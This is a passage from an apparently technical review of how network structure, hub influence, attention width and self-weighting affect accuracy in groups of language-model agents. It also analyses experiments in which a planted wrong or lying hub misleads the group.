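The token savings are much clearer than the gains in accuracy. The leader design used about a tenth as many tokens as debate, and between a fifth and a quarter as many as the vote. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, it got four more right than the vote with Gemini and two more with GPT-4.1-mini, differences that chance could explain. GPT-4.1-mini also scored higher on the hardest problems than on the mixed set, so something other than difficulty, perhaps the required answer format, probably affected the scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the leader design scored 65.2%,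 the vote 62.7% and debate 62.1%.

Yoa and colleagues explain the gains with the martingale argument. Only the leader takes in the others' messages, and only when it is unsure, so its belief need not equal the average belief of the agents it reads. The theorem therefore no longer applies, but this alone does not guarantee a gain. Their proof also assumes that supporters provide a useful lead often enough, that the leader improves when it gets one, and that it does no worse on average when it does not. As the tally model showed, a leader that knows more than its supporters could lose accuracy by listening to them.

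The leader and supporters ran on the same model, so the experiment does not test whether the leader should be the most capable agent. It does show that a group can save most of the tokens by replacing all-to-all debate with directed exchanges around one agent that decides. Part of the gain may come from the leader's second attempt rather than from the supporters. A useful comparison would be a leader that rechecks its uncertain answers without supporters, because self-checking did well in *The Cost of Consensus*.

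The savings come from skipping the supporters whenever the leader's confidence is high, which leaves its confident errors unchecked. On MATH-500, about 14.5% of the answers in the highest confidence band were wrong. Yoa and colleagues argue that forcing a debate on these questions would often not help, because supporters running on the same model tend to miss the same errors as the leader. A more capable leader should make fewer such errors, which is a good reason to spend the money on the central model. But supporters weaker than the leader may be even less able to spot the errors that remain.

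## The case for spreading influence evenly

Even a very capable central agent sometimes makes mistakes, and the group can correct them only if the other agents' opinions still affect its answer. The case for spreading influence evenly rests on classical models of repeated averaging, which long predate language models.

### Repeated averaging

The basic model goes back to the statistician Morris DeGroot (1974). Each agent holds a number, such as an estimate of a quantity or the probability that a claim is true. In every round, it replaces this number with a weighted average of the opinions it sees, usually including its own:

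x_i(t+1) = Σ_j a_ij·x_j(t),

where a_ij is the weight that agent i gives agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and never change. If messages can travel from every agent to every other, and at least one agent gives its own opinion some weight, all opinions converge to the same number. Without any such self-weight they may not, since two agents that simply adopt each other's opinion will swap forever.

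The number they converge to is a weighted sum of the first opinions, Σ w_i·x_i(0). The influence weights w_i add up to 1 and satisfy

w_j = Σ_i w_i·a_ij,

so an agent is influential if influential agents listen to it. The weights are easy to find when links run both ways and each agent gives equal weight to every opinion it averages. Let d_i be the number of those opinions, which is the agent's degree plus one for its own. Then w_i = d_i/Σd_j, and influence is proportional to the number of links.

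Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, used this model to work out when a large group finds the truth. They assume that each agent's first opinion equals the truth plus an independent error with mean zero and some minimum variance. As the group grows, its long-run opinion then converges to the truth if and only if the largest influence weight tends to zero. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose an agent's weight never falls below 0.2. At least a fifth of its error then stays in the group's opinion, however many others join. When links run both ways and each agent weights its links equally, the condition is that the best-connected agent's share of all links tends to zero.

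### Effective sample size

Real groups of agents are small, so it helps to know how much a given network loses. If the first opinions have independent errors with the same variance s², the variance of the group's long-run opinion is s²·Σw_i². A plain average of N independent opinions has variance s²/N. The two are equal when N is

N_eff = 1/Σw_i²,

the effective sample size, a measure that Liu and colleagues take from survey statistics. For equal averaging over two-way links, it becomes

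N_eff = (Σd_i)²/Σd_i².

This equals the number of agents only if they all have the same degree.

### A star of 25 agents

The figures in this example are calculated from these formulas, not measured in an experiment. In a star of 25 agents, each agent averages its own opinion and its neighbours' opinions equally. The hub averages 25 opinions and each of the 24 peripheral agents averages two, which makes 25 + 48 = 73. The hub's influence weight is therefore 25/73, or 0.34, and each peripheral agent's is 2/73, or 0.03. The effective sample size is 73²/(25² + 24·2²) = 7.4. In a ring of 25 agents, every agent has the same weight and the effective sample size is 25.

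The star loses precision because the hub receives its own opinion back from the other agents. After one exchange, the hub holds the plain average of all 25 first opinions, which is the best estimate available if all agents are equally competent. Each peripheral agent, however, has moved halfway towards the hub's first opinion. In the second exchange, the hub reads that opinion back from 24 agents, so it makes up 48% of the hub's new opinion. Over further exchanges, the hub's first opinion settles at 34% of every agent's opinion. The agents treat repeated information as new, an error that Golub and Jackson deliberately build into the model. A deciding hub would avoid this error if it read the 24 first opinions once, weighted them all equally and stopped.

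Adding agents hardly helps, because the hub's weight with n agents is n/(3n − 2), which tends to one third. The effective sample size therefore never exceeds 9, and if the hub is biased, about a third of its bias stays in the group's opinion no matter how many unbiased agents join.

A hub is a problem if its share of the links does not shrink as the network grows, but a large network can have many hubs without having one like that. If ten of these stars are joined by linking their hubs in a ring, each hub's weight falls to 3.6%, and the 250 agents have an effective sample size of 68. As more stars join, every hub's weight tends to zero. Golub and Jackson likewise conclude that a society with many segments, each with its own leaders, can find the truth if the segments are sufficiently connected.

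### How much better the hub has to be

Effective sample size treats all agents as equally competent, which is exactly what supporters of a capable hub deny. The same star shows when they are right. Let h be the variance of the hub's error and v that of each peripheral agent's. The variance of the group's opinion is

(625h + 96v)/5,329 in the star, and (h + 24v)/625 with equal weights.

The star is more precise if h is below about 18% of v, meaning the hub's typical error is less than 42% of a peripheral agent's. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (Razaq and Altafini, 2025) gives the general condition for unequal weights to be more precise than equal ones, which is that Σw_i²·s_i² is smaller than Σs_i²/n², where w_i is agent i's weight and s_i² is the variance of its error.

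The star's weights are the best possible when h is 8% of v. When h is below about 2% of v, the hub alone is more precise than the star, because the peripheral agents add more error than they remove. A star therefore beats both alternatives only if the hub is much better than the other agents, but not overwhelmingly so.

Suppose a constant bias makes the hub's opinions too high by b on average. Its expected squared error is then h + b², which replaces h in both formulas. Equal weighting is more accurate unless h + b² is below 18% of v. The table shows typical errors, with bias included, for four invented groups of 25.

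| Hub's random error | Hub's bias | Others' random error | Star | Equal weights | Hub alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.27 | 0.99 | 3.16 |

In the second group, the star comes close to the 0.71 that the best weights would give. A bias of 3 units reverses the ranking, although the hub is still more accurate than any other single agent. The star is no longer the better choice once the bias exceeds about 1.85 units. Asking the hub several times and averaging its answers could reduce its random error but not its bias.

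To be worth having in a group of 100 agents, a hub must have a squared error below about 5% of a peripheral agent's, compared with 18% in a group of 25. The threshold falls roughly as 5/n, where n is the number of agents, because the hub keeps a third of the influence while the peripheral agents' errors cancel out more as their number grows. A hub that improves a small group's accuracy may therefore reduce a large group's, as long as the peripheral agents err independently.

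### Stubborn hubs and anchored agents

In DeGroot's model, agents gradually let go of their first opinions. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a version in 1990 in which they keep some attachment to them:

x_i(t+1) = θ_i·x_i(0) + (1 − θ_i)·Σ_j a_ij·x_j(t).

The anchoring weight θ_i ranges from 0, where an agent follows DeGroot's rule, to 1, where it never changes its opinion. Anchored agents usually end up with different opinions, but the average of their final opinions is still a fixed weighted sum of their initial ones.

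Anchoring spreads influence more evenly. If all agents in the star of 25 have θ = 0.5, the hub's weight in the group's average falls from 34% to 22%, and the effective sample size rises from 7.4 to 13.6. However, each agent learns less from the others, so the benefit goes to whoever averages the final opinions. The hub's weight also tends to 20%, rather than zero, as more agents join.

The worst case is a hub that never changes its opinion while every other agent averages its own opinion with the hub's. Each exchange halves the distance between a peripheral agent's opinion and the hub's. After three exchanges, the peripheral agents have moved 88% of the way to the hub's opinion, and eventually they all hold it, so the group's effective sample size is 1.

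*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) shows that under pure averaging, a single stubborn agent eventually brings the whole group to its view from any position, but the speed depends on the network. In the star of 25, a stubborn peripheral agent moves the others only about 3% of the way in three exchanges and needs about 50 to move them halfway. Most debates end long before that, which fits Regan and colleagues' finding that planted agents at the periphery had almost no effect.

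The stubborn wrong hubs in their experiment did far less harm than pure averaging predicts, since the group still got 43.8% of the questions right. One reason may be distance, because many agents in those networks had no direct link to a hub and the debate allowed only three exchanges. Anchoring is another. In the model of Abedini and colleagues, an anchored peripheral agent ends up between its own first opinion and that of a stubborn hub. If a is the weight that it gives its own current opinion when averaging, it covers a fraction

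ψ = (1 − θ)(1 − a)/(1 − (1 − θ)·a)

of the distance. With a = 0.5, as in the star, it goes two thirds of the way if θ is 0.2 and one third of the way if θ is 0.5.

Averaging with fixed weights also cannot explain why the agents in that experiment adopted correct answers more readily than wrong ones, because agents in the model give a neighbour's opinion the same weight whether the opinion is right or wrong.

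With anchoring, an agent's position affects the final result as well as the speed. Suppose every ordinary agent in a group of 25 has ψ = 1/3. Under the formulas of Abedini and colleagues, a stubborn hub in a star accounts for 36% of the group's average opinion, compared with 6% for a stubborn agent in a complete network and 4.5% for one at the edge of a star. As the group grows, the hub's share approaches one third and the other two approach zero, if agents weight their neighbours equally. These figures are a strong argument for spreading links evenly when nobody knows which agent might be stubborn and wrong, but they favour the star if the stubborn agent is right.

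### Where language models depart from the theory

The theory describes numerical opinions, but most experiments with language models use questions with a few fixed options. The theory fits these experiments better if each opinion is treated as the probability that an agent assigns to the correct answer, but a small difference in belief can still reverse the result of a vote. Suppose that the hub of the star is certain of a wrong answer and each peripheral agent starts with a belief of 0.7 in the right one. They converge on 0.46, and if each then votes for the likelier of two options, the vote is unanimously wrong. If the peripheral agents start at 0.8 and the hub's influence stays the same, they converge on 0.53 and the vote is unanimously right. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) therefore models debate as a series of choices between options, with a parameter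 for how strongly each agent conforms.

Averaging also keeps every opinion within the range of the initial opinions. If all agents start between 100 and 140, they can never reach 150, even if 150 is correct. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups running on some models move outside their initial range.

For groups of copies, the most serious problem is the assumption of independent errors. If all agents have the same error variance s² and any two agents' errors have correlation r, the variance of the group's opinion is

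s²·[r + (1 − r)·Σw_i²].

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 between leading models. At that correlation, 25 agents have an effective sample size of 1.25 in the star and 1.28 with equal weights, so spreading influence evenly would gain almost nothing.

Correlated errors can also be a reason to give the hub more influence. Suppose that the 24 peripheral agents' errors are correlated at 0.77, while the hub runs on a different model and errs independently of them. The star then beats equal weighting as long as the hub's error variance is less than 3.3 times a peripheral agent's, compared with 18% of it when all the agents err independently. The hub deserves more influence, even if it is less accurate than its neighbours, because only its errors are independent of the rest of the group's. Such a hub may be hard to find, since the 0.77 correlation comes from models made by different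 companies.

Razaq and Altafini show that when agents' errors are correlated, some of the best weights may be negative. For example, if two agents have typical errors of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 1.33 and −0.33. When the less accurate agent's estimate is much higher than the other's, the better one is probably a little too high as well, so the best estimate lies below both. A network in which agents only move towards each other's opinions cannot reach that estimate.

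Copies of one model may also share a bias, and averaging doesn't remove it because the influence weights add up to 1. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a bias in groups of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. Each group ran on one model (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3), and the experimenters assigned the agents different starting positions. Mathematical models of opinion averaging predicted the group's mean opinion much better, with up to 88% less error, when they included a drift of all agents towards one shared opinion. Anchoring the agents to their assigned positions in these models made almost no difference.

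In this model, the shared opinion's part in the agents' long-run opinions is its weight divided by the sum of its weight and the anchoring weight. Calculated from the fitted weights, that share is between 88% and 100% for every combination of language model and topic, whoever is linked to whom, so a different network could hardly have changed the groups' long-run opinions. But Probine and colleagues caution that the drift may partly reflect the prompts or the way they scored messages. They also measured stances, not correct answers, and agents solving a maths problem may have more reason to follow a neighbour's argument.

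Abedini and colleagues found that Friedkin and Johnsen's model closely matches the behavior of language-model agents from several model families, in both star and complete networks. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports a good fit for most of the models tested but a poor one for Mistral Large. These results conflict less with the shared drift than they may seem to, because Abedini and colleagues count a leaning acquired in training as part of the belief that anchors an agent.

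The theory also takes the weights as given. Golub and Jackson call their process rigid for this reason, and one of their examples shows how much the weights matter. In a star, let p be the weight that each peripheral agent gives the hub and q the total weight that the hub gives the periphery. The hub's influence is p/(p + q). In the star of 25, p is 1/2 and q is 24/25, which gives the 34%. If q were only 0.1, the hub's influence would rise to 83%. If instead each peripheral agent gave the hub only 4% of its weight, all 25 agents would have equal influence without any change to the links.

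## The case that a hub's power depends on how others read it

In Golub and Jackson's star, the hub had 4% of the influence in one case and 83% in another, although the links were the same, because the agents gave each other different weights. Liu and colleagues therefore treat links only as a record of who could influence whom, and try to derive the weights. They argue that because a language model's prompt has limited room, an agent takes in only part of what reaches it and concentrates on the most prominent sources. On this view, a hub's power depends on both how many agents it can reach and how narrowly they read.

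### From exposure to influence

The model calculates how much influence each source j has on each reader i. It starts with exposure, W_ij, which is the share of i's received messages that came from j, with older messages weighted less. Each reader's exposures sum to 1.

The model then measures how prominent a source is in the whole group, which Liu and colleagues call its social power:

π_j = (1 − ζ)/n + ζ·Σ_i π_i·W_ij.

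Every agent gets the same base amount of power, and the rest of its power depends on how much powerful agents read it. Google's PageRank scores web pages in a similar way. The factor ζ, which ranges from 0 to just below 1, sets how much this second part counts. When ζ is 0, all agents have equal power.

Multiplying exposure by power gives a score, s_ij = W_ij·π_j, so a source needs both to matter to a reader. The last step turns the scores into influence:

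C_ij = s_ij^(1/β) / Σ_k s_ik^(1/β).

β is the attention width, where "attention" means how a reader divides influence among its sources, not the mechanism inside language models. At β = 1, influence is proportional to the score. A smaller β enlarges the differences between sources, and a larger β shrinks them. With β = 1 and ζ = 0, influence equals exposure and the model reduces to DeGroot's.

In an invented group of four, agent D reads the hub and agents B and C. The last four columns show, in rounded figures, how D divides its attention.

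| Source | Exposure | Power | Score | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.160 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.072 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The hub's score is 2.2 times B's. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, and the hub has about 2,900 times as much influence as B. At β = 10 the exponent is 0.1, and the hub has only 8% more influence.

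### Narrow and wide attention in theory

Liu and colleagues consider a group that uses these weights to repeatedly average independent, equally precise estimates. Every other agent gives its highest score to the hub, and the hub gives its highest score to one of them. They prove that if attention is narrow enough, the effective sample size is at most 8, however many agents join. As attention narrows further, the effective sample size falls towards 2, because the group's final opinion approaches the average of two initial opinions, the hub's and that of the agent it scores highest.

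How narrow is narrow enough depends on the hub's lead. Let g be the natural logarithm of the ratio between an agent's highest and second-highest score, taking the smallest such value in the group, and let d be the largest number of sources that any agent sees. The limit of 8 holds if

β ≤ g / ln(2(d − 1)).

If every agent's top source scores ten times as high as its second, the limit applies up to β = 0.60 when agents see 24 sources, and up to β = 0.30 when they see 1,000. The limit doesn't grow with the size of the group, but if agents in a larger group also see more sources, their attention must be somewhat narrower for the theorem to guarantee the limit.

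Agents with very wide attention give equal weight to every source they can see, but this cannot help an agent whose only source is the hub. With equal weights and two-way links, the model gives the same result as equal averaging in the classical theory, so the star of 25 agents still has an effective sample size of only 7.4.

Liu and colleagues also calculated effective sample sizes for groups of 12 agents on several networks. In a scale-free network, the effective sample size was 3.0 with narrow attention and 9.8 with wide attention. In a random network, it was 2.8 with narrow attention and 11.1 with wide attention. Random networks have no large hubs, but some agent always has slightly more links than the rest, and narrow attention can turn that small lead into dominance. The effective sample size stayed at 12 under both settings only in the network where every agent had the same number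 of links. Under narrow attention, choosing a random network over a scale-free one would therefore do little to protect a group.

### Experiments with a confidently wrong hub

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on language models with HiddenBench, a set of problems in which the facts that every agent knows point to a wrong answer. The correct answer follows only from private clues that the experimenters give to different agents.

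In one problem, a field team must escape a chemical spill and can go to Maple Lodge, Pine Retreat or Cedar Station. All four agents are told that Maple Lodge is an official safe site. The hub is also told that the chemical cloud is drifting towards Pine Retreat, a second agent that the road to Maple Lodge has washed out, and a third that Cedar Station has a working emergency radio. The fourth agent gets no additional clue. At β = 0.1, it read only the hub's message and chose Maple Lodge. At β = 10, it read all three messages and correctly chose Cedar Station. The three senders had each recommended a different place, so the fourth agent had no majority to follow and had to combine their clues.

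In the main experiment, 24 agents running on Qwen2.5-7B discussed such problems for five rounds. The experimenters gave the hub a fixed wrong answer and made it ignore everyone else. They ran the experiment five times, with 12 problems each time.

They also used Werewolf, a game in which a group must find the one secret werewolf among its players. Each innocent player held a true alibi clue, and together the clues identified the werewolf. The werewolf occupied the hub and accused an innocent player. The largest groups had 16 players.

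| Task and group size | Hub | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Accuracy, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, 8 | fixed wrong answer | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| HiddenBench, 8 | ordinary agent | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| HiddenBench, 24 | fixed wrong answer | 5.0% | 76.7% |
| Werewolf, 6 | false accusation | 0% | 87% |
| Werewolf, 6 | no false accusation | 71% | 91% |
| Werewolf, 16 | false accusation | 0% | 58.5% |
| Werewolf, 16 | no false accusation | 16.0% | 58.5% |

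Liu and colleagues report a gain of 64 percentage points on HiddenBench and 61 on Werewolf from switching from narrow to wide attention. Their detailed results for the largest groups imply gains of 72 and 58.5 points, but the effect is very large either way.

With wide attention, groups of eight scored about the same on HiddenBench whether the hub was wrong or ordinary. In Regan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, two wrong hubs lowered the group's score by 21 points. One likely reason is that the HiddenBench clues, once combined, show that the hub is wrong, whereas an agent solving a school mathematics problem can check the hub's reasoning only against its own and its neighbours'.

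Adding agents did not weaken the effect of a wrong hub. With narrow attention, HiddenBench groups of 8, 16 and 24 scored 8.3%, 8.3% and 5.0%, and Werewolf groups of every size from 6 to 16 scored zero. With wide attention, Werewolf scores fell from 87% with six players to 59% with sixteen, perhaps because larger groups had more alibis to combine and more suspects to choose from.

The hub's lie was only part of the problem. In the Werewolf groups of 16, accuracy with narrow attention was only 16% even when the werewolf accused nobody. Wide attention raised it by 42.5 points, so most of the 58.5-point gain in the game with the lie probably came from letting players see the alibis. The lie mattered much more in the groups of six.

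The scoring rule on HiddenBench may also have exaggerated the collapse. The group's answer was the first one all agents agreed on, or the majority's choice after the last round if they never agreed. The planted hub never gave up its wrong answer, so that was the only answer the group could agree on unanimously. If all the other agents adopted it, even briefly, it became the group's final answer, whereas a group that had found the correct answer could still lose it in a later round.

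### Who narrows the attention?

In these experiments, the attention width β was a setting in the software that wrote the prompts, and the language model never received it. Before each round, the software ranked an agent's peers by calculated influence and added their messages to the prompt, starting with the most influential, until those peers made up 90% of the total influence. In the invented group of four, agent D's prompt would include only the hub's message at β = 0.3, because the hub alone accounts for 92% of the influence. At β = 10, it would include all three peers' messages.

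The narrow condition therefore amounts to a different network, in which the other agents read only the hub. DeGroot's model would predict the same collapse on that network without any theory of attention. Adding agents made no difference because the new agents' messages never reached the others. The experiments show how much damage a wrong hub does when it is all that agents see, but they do not show that an agent with 23 messages in its prompt would concentrate on the hub's.

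With wide attention, Qwen2.5-7B agents usually found the answer once the other messages were in the prompt, which suggests that they did not concentrate on the hub in these tasks. But the prompts encouraged this by telling the agents to pool everyone's facts. The prompts also labelled each message with its weight, which gave the hub only a moderate lead in the chemical-spill problem at β = 10 (0.42, against 0.29 for each of the other two messages). A clearer test would give agents every message, leave out the weights, and vary only which sender appears prominent.

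The distinction may matter less to developers. Their software sets an attention width if it selects, ranks or shortens the messages agents read, even if nobody intended it to.

The model did better at predicting agents' numerical estimates. Liu and colleagues gave agents noisy estimates of a number and compared the group's result with the weighted average the model predicts. The prediction explained 74% of the variation in results, compared with 28% for a plain average of the first estimates. The software imposed the weights here too, but the agents' answers followed them quite closely. In a related test with 12 agents, a wrong leader and narrow attention, the group's error was about 42 when social power counted and 5.5 when the experimenters removed its effect by setting ζ to 0. Apparently, narrow attention can only enlarge a lead that an agent already has.

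Wider attention did not help in every setting. On ordinary debate questions, where agents had no private clues to share, accuracy with a wrong hub rose only from 30% to 37%, which could be due to chance. When the agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, wider attention raised HiddenBench accuracy from 2% to 27% with a wrong hub but lowered it from 55% to 33% with an ordinary hub. Liu and colleagues conclude that extra messages can hurt a model that is weaker at combining them. The best attention width therefore depends on the reader's ability as well as the hub's.

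### Putting a price on attention

Reading every message is expensive in large groups. Liu and colleagues therefore propose exposure pricing, which keeps attention narrow but stops any source from taking too much of it. Each source has a price y_j, which starts at 1 and divides its weight for every reader:

C_ij = (s_ij^(1/β)/y_j) / Σ_k (s_ik^(1/β)/y_k).

After each round, the software multiplies each source's price by the total attention the source received, Σ_i C_ij. If a source receives three agents' worth of attention, its price triples, and if it receives half an agent's worth, its price halves. Prices stop changing when every source receives exactly one agent's worth. All agents then have equal influence on the group's estimate, and the effective sample size equals the number of agents.

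Suppose the hub in the invented group receives 2.4 agents' worth of attention at β = 0.3, while B and C receive 0.6 each and D receives 0.4. After one price change, the weight D gives the hub falls from 0.92 to 0.74, and the weight it gives B rises from 0.06 to 0.21. The hub's weight alone no longer reaches 90%, so B's message is added to D's prompt.

With one price change per round and narrow attention, accuracy rose over the discussion from 10% to 61% on HiddenBench with 24 agents, and from 5% to 18% on Werewolf with 16. Letting the prices settle fully in every round raised accuracy on Werewolf to 24%. The Werewolf groups had scored 16% without the false accusation or pricing, so pricing seems to have undone the effect of the lie, but it could not make up for the alibis that narrow attention kept out of the prompts.

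When attention was already wide, however, pricing lowered accuracy under a wrong hub, from 73% to 60% in HiddenBench groups of eight and from 87% to 48% in Werewolf groups of six. Pricing is therefore better used in groups that cannot show agents everything than added as an extra safeguard in groups that can.

### When the dominant source is right

A source's price depends on how much attention it gets, not on whether it is right, so pricing discounts a knowledgeable hub as heavily as a mistaken one. Liu and colleagues also tried pricing with an ordinary hub on HiddenBench. In groups of eight, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 68.3% with narrow attention and from 71.7% to 76.7% with wide attention. They did not test a hub that defended the right answer on either task, so the accuracy lost to pricing in that case has to be estimated.

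In the earlier group of 25, where one agent has a typical error of 1 unit and the others have 5, equal influence gives a typical error of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for the best weights. The error can be much larger when the strong agent is a hub that reads few others. In the theorem's extreme case, the hub reads only one agent and the group settles on the average of their two estimates, which has a typical error of 2.55. If the hub kept its own estimate, the error would be 1.

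The HiddenBench results for groups of eight allow another rough estimate. With narrow attention and a wrong hub, accuracy was 8.3% without pricing and 66.7% with it. If a right hub made the unpriced group correct every time, and the hub were right with probability c, the unpriced group's expected accuracy would be (8.3 + 91.7c)%. Pricing would then give higher accuracy whenever c is below 0.64, as long as the priced group does no worse with a right hub than with a wrong one. Above 0.64, which group is more accurate depends on how much a right hub helps the priced group.

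The only direct evidence with capable hubs comes from the colouring task. Pricing reduced conflicts in that task but did not remove the advantage of placing strong agents at the centre. With 16 agents, that advantage was 6.4 conflicts with pricing and 5.8 without it. However, the task does not test whether a hub can persuade others of a right answer.

Prices can also give each agent a chosen share of influence instead of an equal one, which is how the model reaches the most precise weighting. To set those shares, the developer has to know in advance how accurate each agent is.

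### How agents respond to their neighbours

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* measures a reader's response directly instead of setting it in software. Its agents ran on mistral:7b, a small open model, and decided whether to share one of four political posts. Each prompt included the number of accounts the agent followed and how many of them had shared the post. The researchers repeated each prompt 200 times to estimate the probability of sharing for every combination.

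An agent with 2 sharers among its 10 contacts shared the post at most 1% of the time, while one with 20 among 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The two cases would have had the same effect if agents weighted their contacts equally, as in the averaging examples. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once 28% to 34% of their contacts had done so, but agents with 152 contacts needed only 8% to 12%. That is still more contacts, roughly 12 to 18 compared with 6 or 7, so the threshold was neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number.

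A minority of an agent's contacts can win it over more easily if it is a hub of this kind than if it is peripheral. If discussions of factual questions worked the same way, a few agents with the right answer could correct a mistaken hub, but a few with the wrong answer could also mislead a hub that was right.

The researchers then simulated how posts spread through networks of 1,000 agents. In a scale-free network, predictions of the final share of agents who had shared a post were off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points, depending on the post, when they ignored the number of contacts. The error was zero in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, and it grew as the numbers became more unequal. Knowing who is linked to whom is therefore least sufficient for predicting spread in networks that have hubs. The chance of sharing also depended on the post's content. When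 one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent had an 82% chance of sharing it if it supported gun ownership, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

These results support the broad claim that influence depends on the reader, but not the specific claim that readers concentrate on powerful sources. The prompts gave only counts, so no contact stood out. Agents were also told to maximise engagement, and an agent can share a post without judging it true.

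Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) found in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* that the model an agent runs on can matter too. They had groups of 48 agents judge 20 statements about which drugs treat which conditions. In each of ten rounds, the agents saw how many of their neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, along with those neighbours' assigned roles, such as "chemist". Some groups ran entirely on one general-purpose Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Others mixed it with 14 versions fine-tuned (trained further) for fields such as medicine or mathematics.

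The study measured the change in consensus, the share of agents who held the most common view. An early version, with 1,280 simulations, reported that network structure had a minimal effect on consensus, whereas specialists more than doubled the shift. In the current version, with 2,560 simulations, Savcisens and colleagues report that consensus rose by 3 to 4 percentage points in general-purpose groups with random roles, and by 17 to 19 points once specialists joined. Specialists had a somewhat larger effect in random networks than in small-world ones, but the direction of the effect was the same in every type of network.

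Part of the difference comes from where the groups started. Most of the general-purpose groups agreed completely before any discussion, so their consensus could not rise, while the mixed groups started at about 70% agreement. The mixed groups also ended with less agreement than the general-purpose ones. Neither random nor small-world networks produce large hubs, so the small effect of network structure is weak evidence of what a hub would do.

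Adding specialists made some agents consistently more influential, although differences between agents explained at most 6% of the variation in influence. Giving specialists roles that matched their training had no detectable effect on consensus. In a preliminary test, the medical specialist judged only 12 of the 20 statements correctly (60%), while the other models averaged 46%, so a group could move towards its best-informed member and still agree on a wrong answer.

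## Whether other agents can make up for a weak or overconfident decider

A deciding hub can read every report and still answer wrongly, because it must also choose how far to trust those reports over its own judgement. Han and colleagues studied this choice using groups of seven agents and 448 claims that editors of the fact-checking site Snopes had rated in the first half of 2025. Of these, 252 were false, so an agent that called every claim false would score 0.56. Most groups ran on a single model, either GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

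In the star, the hub reads the six reports and gives its verdict, and the software then pools all seven verdicts. In a second design, a hierarchy, four agents report to two intermediate agents, which report to a root.

### When the hub's confidence outweighs the reports

The pooling rule is easier to interpret when rearranged around the hub. As before, p is the hub's stated confidence and α its self-weight, which runs from 0 (only the reports count) to 1 (only the hub's verdict counts). Let A be the summed confidence of the agents that agree with the hub and D that of the agents that disagree. The hub's side then holds this share of the total weight:

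[α·p + (1 − α)·A] / [α·p + (1 − α)·(A + D)].

Ties aside, the hub's verdict stands if the share exceeds one half, which simplifies to

p > [(1 − α)/α]·(D − A).

In the toilet-lid example, with one ally and five dissenters, the outcome switched at a stated confidence of 0.8. The table shows how that threshold changes for other splits and self-weights, again with all six peers at a confidence of 0.6. Its values are calculated from the rule, not measured.

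| Peers against and for the hub | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against, 2 for | cannot prevail | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 5 against, 1 for | cannot prevail | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 6 against | cannot prevail | cannot prevail | 0.40 |

At a self-weight of 0.5, the hub can only break ties. At 0.9, it can overrule all six peers even when it is less confident than any of them. At 0.75, overconfidence matters most when five peers disagree with the hub, because the hub's reported confidence then determines whether its answer prevails.

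If all seven agents overstate their confidence by the same factor, the rule gives the same answer as if they were all well calibrated. The risk comes when the hub overstates its confidence more than its peers do, which seems more likely when the hub runs on a different model. That extra confidence would also lead the group to the right answer whenever the hub was right and the five dissenters were wrong, so it does net harm only if the hub is no more reliable than its peers when it insists on its answer.

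### What self-weight did to accuracy

In Han and colleagues' results, the hub's accuracy rises with self-weight up to 0.75 and then falls at 1, with all three models and in both the star and the hierarchy, although they report a monotonic rise. Each cell below gives the hub's accuracy in the star after pooling, followed by the average accuracy of the six peripheral agents.

| Self-weight α | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 |
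|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67, 0.62 | 0.69, 0.65 | 0.66, 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.73, 0.68 | 0.75, 0.71 | 0.74, 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.76, 0.71 | 0.77, 0.73 | 0.76, 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.69 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.78, 0.74 |

The second number in each cell should not vary with the hub's self-weight, because the peripheral agents answer before the hub and do not read any other agent's answer. Yet the accuracy of the Llama agents ranges from 0.62 to 0.80. That figure is averaged over six agents, 448 claims and ten runs, so chance should move it by about a percentage point at most. Something else must have differed between the settings.

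Whatever it was, it probably explains much of the hub's improvement too, since the hub seems to have done better largely because it received better reports. The hub's lead over its peers is 4 or 5 points at a self-weight of 0 and doesn't rise steadily after that. With Llama, the lead disappears at 0.75, the setting that looks best. The rule also supports this explanation. When peers have a confidence of 0.6, a hub at 0.25 or 0.5 has almost no power to overrule them, yet accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points between 0 and 0.5.

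Self-weight also measures only part of the peers' influence on the hub. The hub reads their reports before it gives a verdict, and the rule then counts the same reports again. A self-weight of 1 removes the second count, but the hub has still read the reports. If the drop between self-weights of 0.75 and 1 is real, a likely reason is that the second count lets a nearly unanimous group overrule a hub that the reports did not persuade.

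### Does the hub's competence cap the group?

Han and colleagues tested whether better peers can compensate for a weak decider. They split the peripheral agents into two branches, one running on the hub's model and the other on a different model, with self-weight fixed at 0.75. They conclude that the hub's competence largely caps the group's reliability.

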